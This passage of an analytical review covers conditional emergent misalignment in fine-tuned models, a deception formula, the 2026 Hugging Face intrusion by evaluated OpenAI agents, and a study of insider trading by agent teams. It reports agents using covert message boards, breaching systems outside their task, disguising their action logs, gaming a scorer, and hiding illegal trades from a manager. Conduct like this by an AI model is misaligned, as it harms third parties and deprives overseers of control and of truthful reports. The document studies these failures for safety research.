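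Li and colleagues argue that such results depend on the training data. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice changed the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77. For bad medical advice and insecure code, the similarity was about zero. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it misbehave more.

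The dispute affects how to test models. If a general trait causes the behaviour, a few standard questions should reveal it in any model, but if similarity to the training matters more, testers need questions that resemble that training.

If Li and colleagues' finding applies to a model trained on Werewolf, the model should deceive more in an argument about whom to trust than in a programming task. This is a guess, because their training data contained no games or negotiations. Testing it would require measuring the distance from the game to many other tasks, then comparing the model's behaviour on those tasks before and after game training.

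### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Hammond and colleagues asked whether the effects of multi-agent training persist after further fine-tuning. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that these effects could persist without showing up in standard tests. Dubiński and colleagues tried three common remedies and found that each could leave "conditional misalignment", which appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data.

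One remedy is to dilute the harmful data with good data. The experimenters mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, trained three models on each mixture and asked the eight standard questions 100 times each. They then repeated the questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. These are the percentages of misaligned answers:

| Share of insecure code in training | Instruction to answer as Python | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
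|---|---|---|---|
| Any mixture up to 90% | No | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | Yes | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Yes | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the formatting instruction, even a model trained on 90 per cent insecure code looked almost harmless. The questions were the same with and without the instruction, so the instruction must have brought out the misalignment.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the training data was recipes, and the fish recipes contained poison. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, the trained GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to the ordinary questions. But when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

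Such conditional behaviour fits the mixed training data well. If all the harmful examples contain fish and none of the good ones do, a model that adds poison only to fish reproduces both kinds of example exactly.

A second remedy, further training on good behaviour, does not always remove misalignment. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations could pass the standard test, but they still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues.

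The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training prompts that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable, for example by saying that reward hacking is allowed. Training then puts less pressure on the model to adopt the behaviour in general. This worked on standard tests, but prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction brought the misalignment back, even when they had the opposite meaning. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational code was also misaligned when the test prompts included cues from its training.

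Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation only with supervised fine-tuning. It left less conditional misalignment when the model trained on its own outputs or when the examples included reasoning, but some remained. This is encouraging for reinforcement learning, which also trains a model on its own outputs.

Random testing is unlikely to find misalignment that appears only when a prompt contains a rare cue. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue, and a quarter of the answers to those prompts are misaligned. The overall rate is then one in 4,000, and a test with 800 random prompts has only an 18 per cent chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. For a model trained on hidden-role games, testers would do better to use prompts with features of the games, such as named players, secret instructions and votes.

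### What happens in larger models

The best way to study the effect of model size is to compare models from the same family, because developers usually train them on similar data with similar methods. In the study by He and colleagues, for example, the three sizes of Qwen3 ended up about equally good at the games they had trained on.

In early work, emergent misalignment seemed stronger in larger models. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Betley and colleagues found it most reliably in large models such as GPT-4o and much less in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. But GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 come from different developers and differ in much more than size. Later studies consistently produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, even when they trained only a small number of added parameters in a few layers.

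Differences in the training data probably explain much of this contrast. Betley and colleagues' main experiment used insecure code, while some of the later work on small models used bad medical, financial and sporting advice. Li and colleagues found that advice has a stronger effect than code with the same content. The standard test also counts only answers that are both coherent and misaligned, so the measured rate could be lower in small models if fine-tuning makes more of their answers incoherent. The early results therefore do not show that small models are safe from emergent misalignment, and the later ones do not rule out an effect of size. Testing for that effect would require training several sizes of one model family on the same data.

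Two models of nearly the same size can also react very differently to the same training data. When Hu and colleagues mixed 1 per cent bad medical answers into ordinary training data, honesty fell by 25 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, relative to the untrained models. A similar difference between a small model and a much larger one could easily be mistaken for an effect of size.

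Hu and colleagues also report that Llama needed about 30 per cent bad examples before it became clearly more deceptive, while Qwen needed only 2 per cent. These thresholds are doubtful. Llama was deceptive in 26 per cent of cases when all the examples were good, 31 per cent when 30 per cent of them were bad, and 27 per cent when half were bad. Qwen's rate rose from 19 to 23 per cent with 2 per cent bad examples, a difference of about seven deceptive answers out of 180.

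Model size may also affect how well remedies work. Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation prompting was effective at preventing emergent misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter model but less effective in a 7-billion-parameter one. A remedy tested at one size may therefore need retesting at another.

### Skill at deceiving and readiness to deceive

A larger model might deceive more successfully because it lies more often or because its lies are more convincing. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise separates a model's incentive to deceive from its ability to do so, and both from the circumstances that trigger deception. In a game, the number of successful deceptions is

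opportunities × readiness × skill

where readiness is the share of opportunities in which the model tries to deceive, and skill is the share of attempts that succeed. Two invented models show why it helps to measure them separately:

| Model | Readiness | Skill | Successful deceptions per 100 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 30% | 18 |
| Large | 20% | 90% | 18 |

Both models successfully deceive other players equally often, but a developer would have to respond differently to each. The small model lies often, and other players often catch it. The large model rarely lies, but if training or an instruction made it more willing to lie, its successful deceptions could increase up to fivefold.

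Win rates in hidden-role games don't separate a model's readiness to deceive from its skill at deceiving, because they also depend on voting, on teammates and on how easily opponents believe a lie. If the opponents are scaled up along with the deceiver, better detection can cancel out better deception. He et al. average their results for each model size over the concealing and detecting sides, so those results are weak evidence about either readiness or skill.

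An experiment could separate the two by giving several sizes of one model the same chances to gain from lying and testing all their lies on the same listener. It should measure each model before and after the same multi-agent training.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main accounts are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days for the investigation.

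The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them, without the safeguards it uses in its products. They were supposed to have no contact with one another or the internet. Some had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. While looking for other ways to pass, these agents found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

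About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. They shared discoveries and assigned tasks to one another. Some found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed online. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, which gave them access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and four private code repositories.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they wrongly assumed that the scorer would check the record of their actions and reject answers obtained that way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not installed such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

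OpenAI describes the agents' aim somewhat differently, as finding or stealing solutions. Both aims may have played a part, but METR's account better explains why agents that already had the answers kept going. It also fits the agents' interest in falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained actions that an agent had disguised, although all the cases it found were small tests. The agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers.

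Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes one agent that decided not to take part after concluding that another agent's uploads were malicious. Refusal was therefore possible, but one case is not enough to estimate how often it happened. Agents that never joined did not necessarily refuse, since they may have been busy or run out of time.

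Some agents also risked ruining their own tasks in experiments to gather information for the others. This looks like the altruism that evolved among related robots. But the agents that recruited volunteers often looked for those with little budget left, and pressured some that already believed they could not score. These volunteers had little to lose, so even a weak tendency to help would have been enough to make them take part.

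METR's evidence is detailed but hard to check. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR says the analysis contained errors, some of which it probably missed, and it cannot rule out that the analysing agents deliberately deceived it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, but METR says it noted every omission that mattered to its conclusions.

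### How close this was to a deployed system

The intrusion had real victims, but the agents were not running as a product. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Most or all of the others used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber tasks.

OpenAI later measured how often models tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's products. A separate review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it was tested on. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary user's agent would behave this way.

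However, the tendency may remain even when the behaviour drops sharply under product instructions. Dubiński and colleagues' models also went from almost harmless to frequently misaligned when a single instruction changed. OpenAI's result applies to one kind of test, and an unusual prompt or a failure in the surrounding software might bring the behaviour back.

METR notes that improvised message boards have also been reported in incidents involving other companies' agents, so this part of the incident was not unique to OpenAI. Similar training could have produced the boards, but they could also have arisen because many agents with difficult tasks shared the same infrastructure.

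### Why the incident does not identify a training pressure

OpenAI reviewed the records of earlier training and found several pressures that could have contributed:

| Possible pressure | Evidence in OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| Reward for cheating | Cheating increased during training. One agent gained access to a hidden program it was meant to recreate, copied it and received a reward. |
| Tasks with missing or broken tools | Agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some earned a reward after finding an unintended way to finish a task. |
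| Persistence | The model rarely gave up, and agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to use the message board. |
| Training to collaborate | Agents learned to work together through an official tool. Serious unauthorised sharing rose sharply during training, although the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same. |

OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from training with the official tool. If so, multi-agent training affected behaviour in a new setting. But agents had left messages for one another during earlier training, starting in May, and the research model trained while that message board was available. Training runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate may therefore have accidentally become multi-agent training, because one agent's file or advice could help another earn a reward.

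These explanations overlap. An increase in cheating during training shows that something in the training was probably responsible, but not which pressure, because all four acted on the same model over the same period. The model's general ability also improved, and a more capable agent would find more ways to cheat even if it were no more willing to.

Comparisons between agents in the incident give good evidence that hopeless tasks helped to trigger the behaviour. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. But most of the agents ran on the same trained model, so differences between their tasks cannot show which part of its training made it respond this way.

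Comparing the two models does not help much either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size is unlikely to explain why it accounted for 95 per cent of the activity. But that share also depends on how many agents of each model OpenAI launched and how long they ran. Even if the research model had a much stronger tendency to join, the two models' training could differ in many ways.

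A direct experiment would train five models from the same starting point, one with all four pressures and four with a different pressure removed from each. All five would then take the same test in a properly isolated environment. The results might still be hard to interpret. If collaboration training led to an attack only in models that had also learned to probe their surroundings, removing either pressure would prevent the attack, and each would look like the sole cause. Testing every combination of the four pressures would take 16 models.

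Testing versions saved at different stages of the original training would take fewer resources. It could show when the behaviour appeared, and perhaps whether it followed a particular change in the training, but it would not separate the effects of pressures that were present from the start.

METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and its staff could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

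### The effect of working in a group

Some of the behaviour may not have required multi-agent training. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams in a simulated investment firm. The firm publicly advised holding a share, but the agents also received a secret tip about a coming merger. They could trade illegally on the tip, and then had to explain their decision to a manager. No prompt told them to use the tip or to hide it.

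A team consisted of three agents. One gathered information, one recommended a strategy, and one made the trade and reported to the manager. The experimenters used seven open-weight models from three families, with four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, and ran every combination 100 times. GPT-OSS-120B, another language model, classified the results:

| Result | Single agent | Team |
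|---|---|---|
| Traded on the secret tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the reason in the report, among runs with such a trade | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception when questioned, among runs with a deceptive report | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were almost twice as likely as single agents to make the illegal trade, but once they had made it, they were hardly more likely to hide the reason. The overall increase in deception therefore came almost entirely from the increase in illegal trades, so the word "collude" in the study's title is a somewhat misleading description of the main result.

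The same models acted alone and in teams, so differences in training cannot explain the gap. The setting must be responsible, but the experiment does not show which feature of it matters. Working in a team divided the responsibility, produced more text and presented the tip as a colleague's recommendation. The agent that gathered information was also assigned to pass on relevant private signals, which may have made using the tip seem more acceptable. A single agent that worked through all three roles in turn would be a useful control.

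Teams and single agents differed most when pressure conflicted with the instructions. When the firm's survival was at stake and the instructions stressed ethical conduct, persistent deception was 71 percentage points more common in teams than in single agents. With ruthless instructions the gap was only 19 points, partly because single agents already deceived often. A developer who tested only single agents with ethical instructions could therefore seriously underestimate how often the same model would deceive in a team.

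Onyame and colleagues also found that good behaviour can carry over. They fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading or teams. The share of teams that made the illegal trade fell from 68 to 37 per cent, and the share that kept up a deception fell from 62 to 30 per cent. A smaller honest model then gave each larger model word-by-word guidance on the larger model's own answers, and the share that kept up a deception fell to 15 per cent.

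This extra stage did not help in every setting. When Llama-3.1-8B agents passed their work along a chain and the risk of detection was high, illegal trades rose from 15 per cent after the first stage to 20 per cent after the second. The teams also worked in the same simulated firm throughout, for only a few exchanges at a time. The agents in the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, had days to recruit others and try new approaches.
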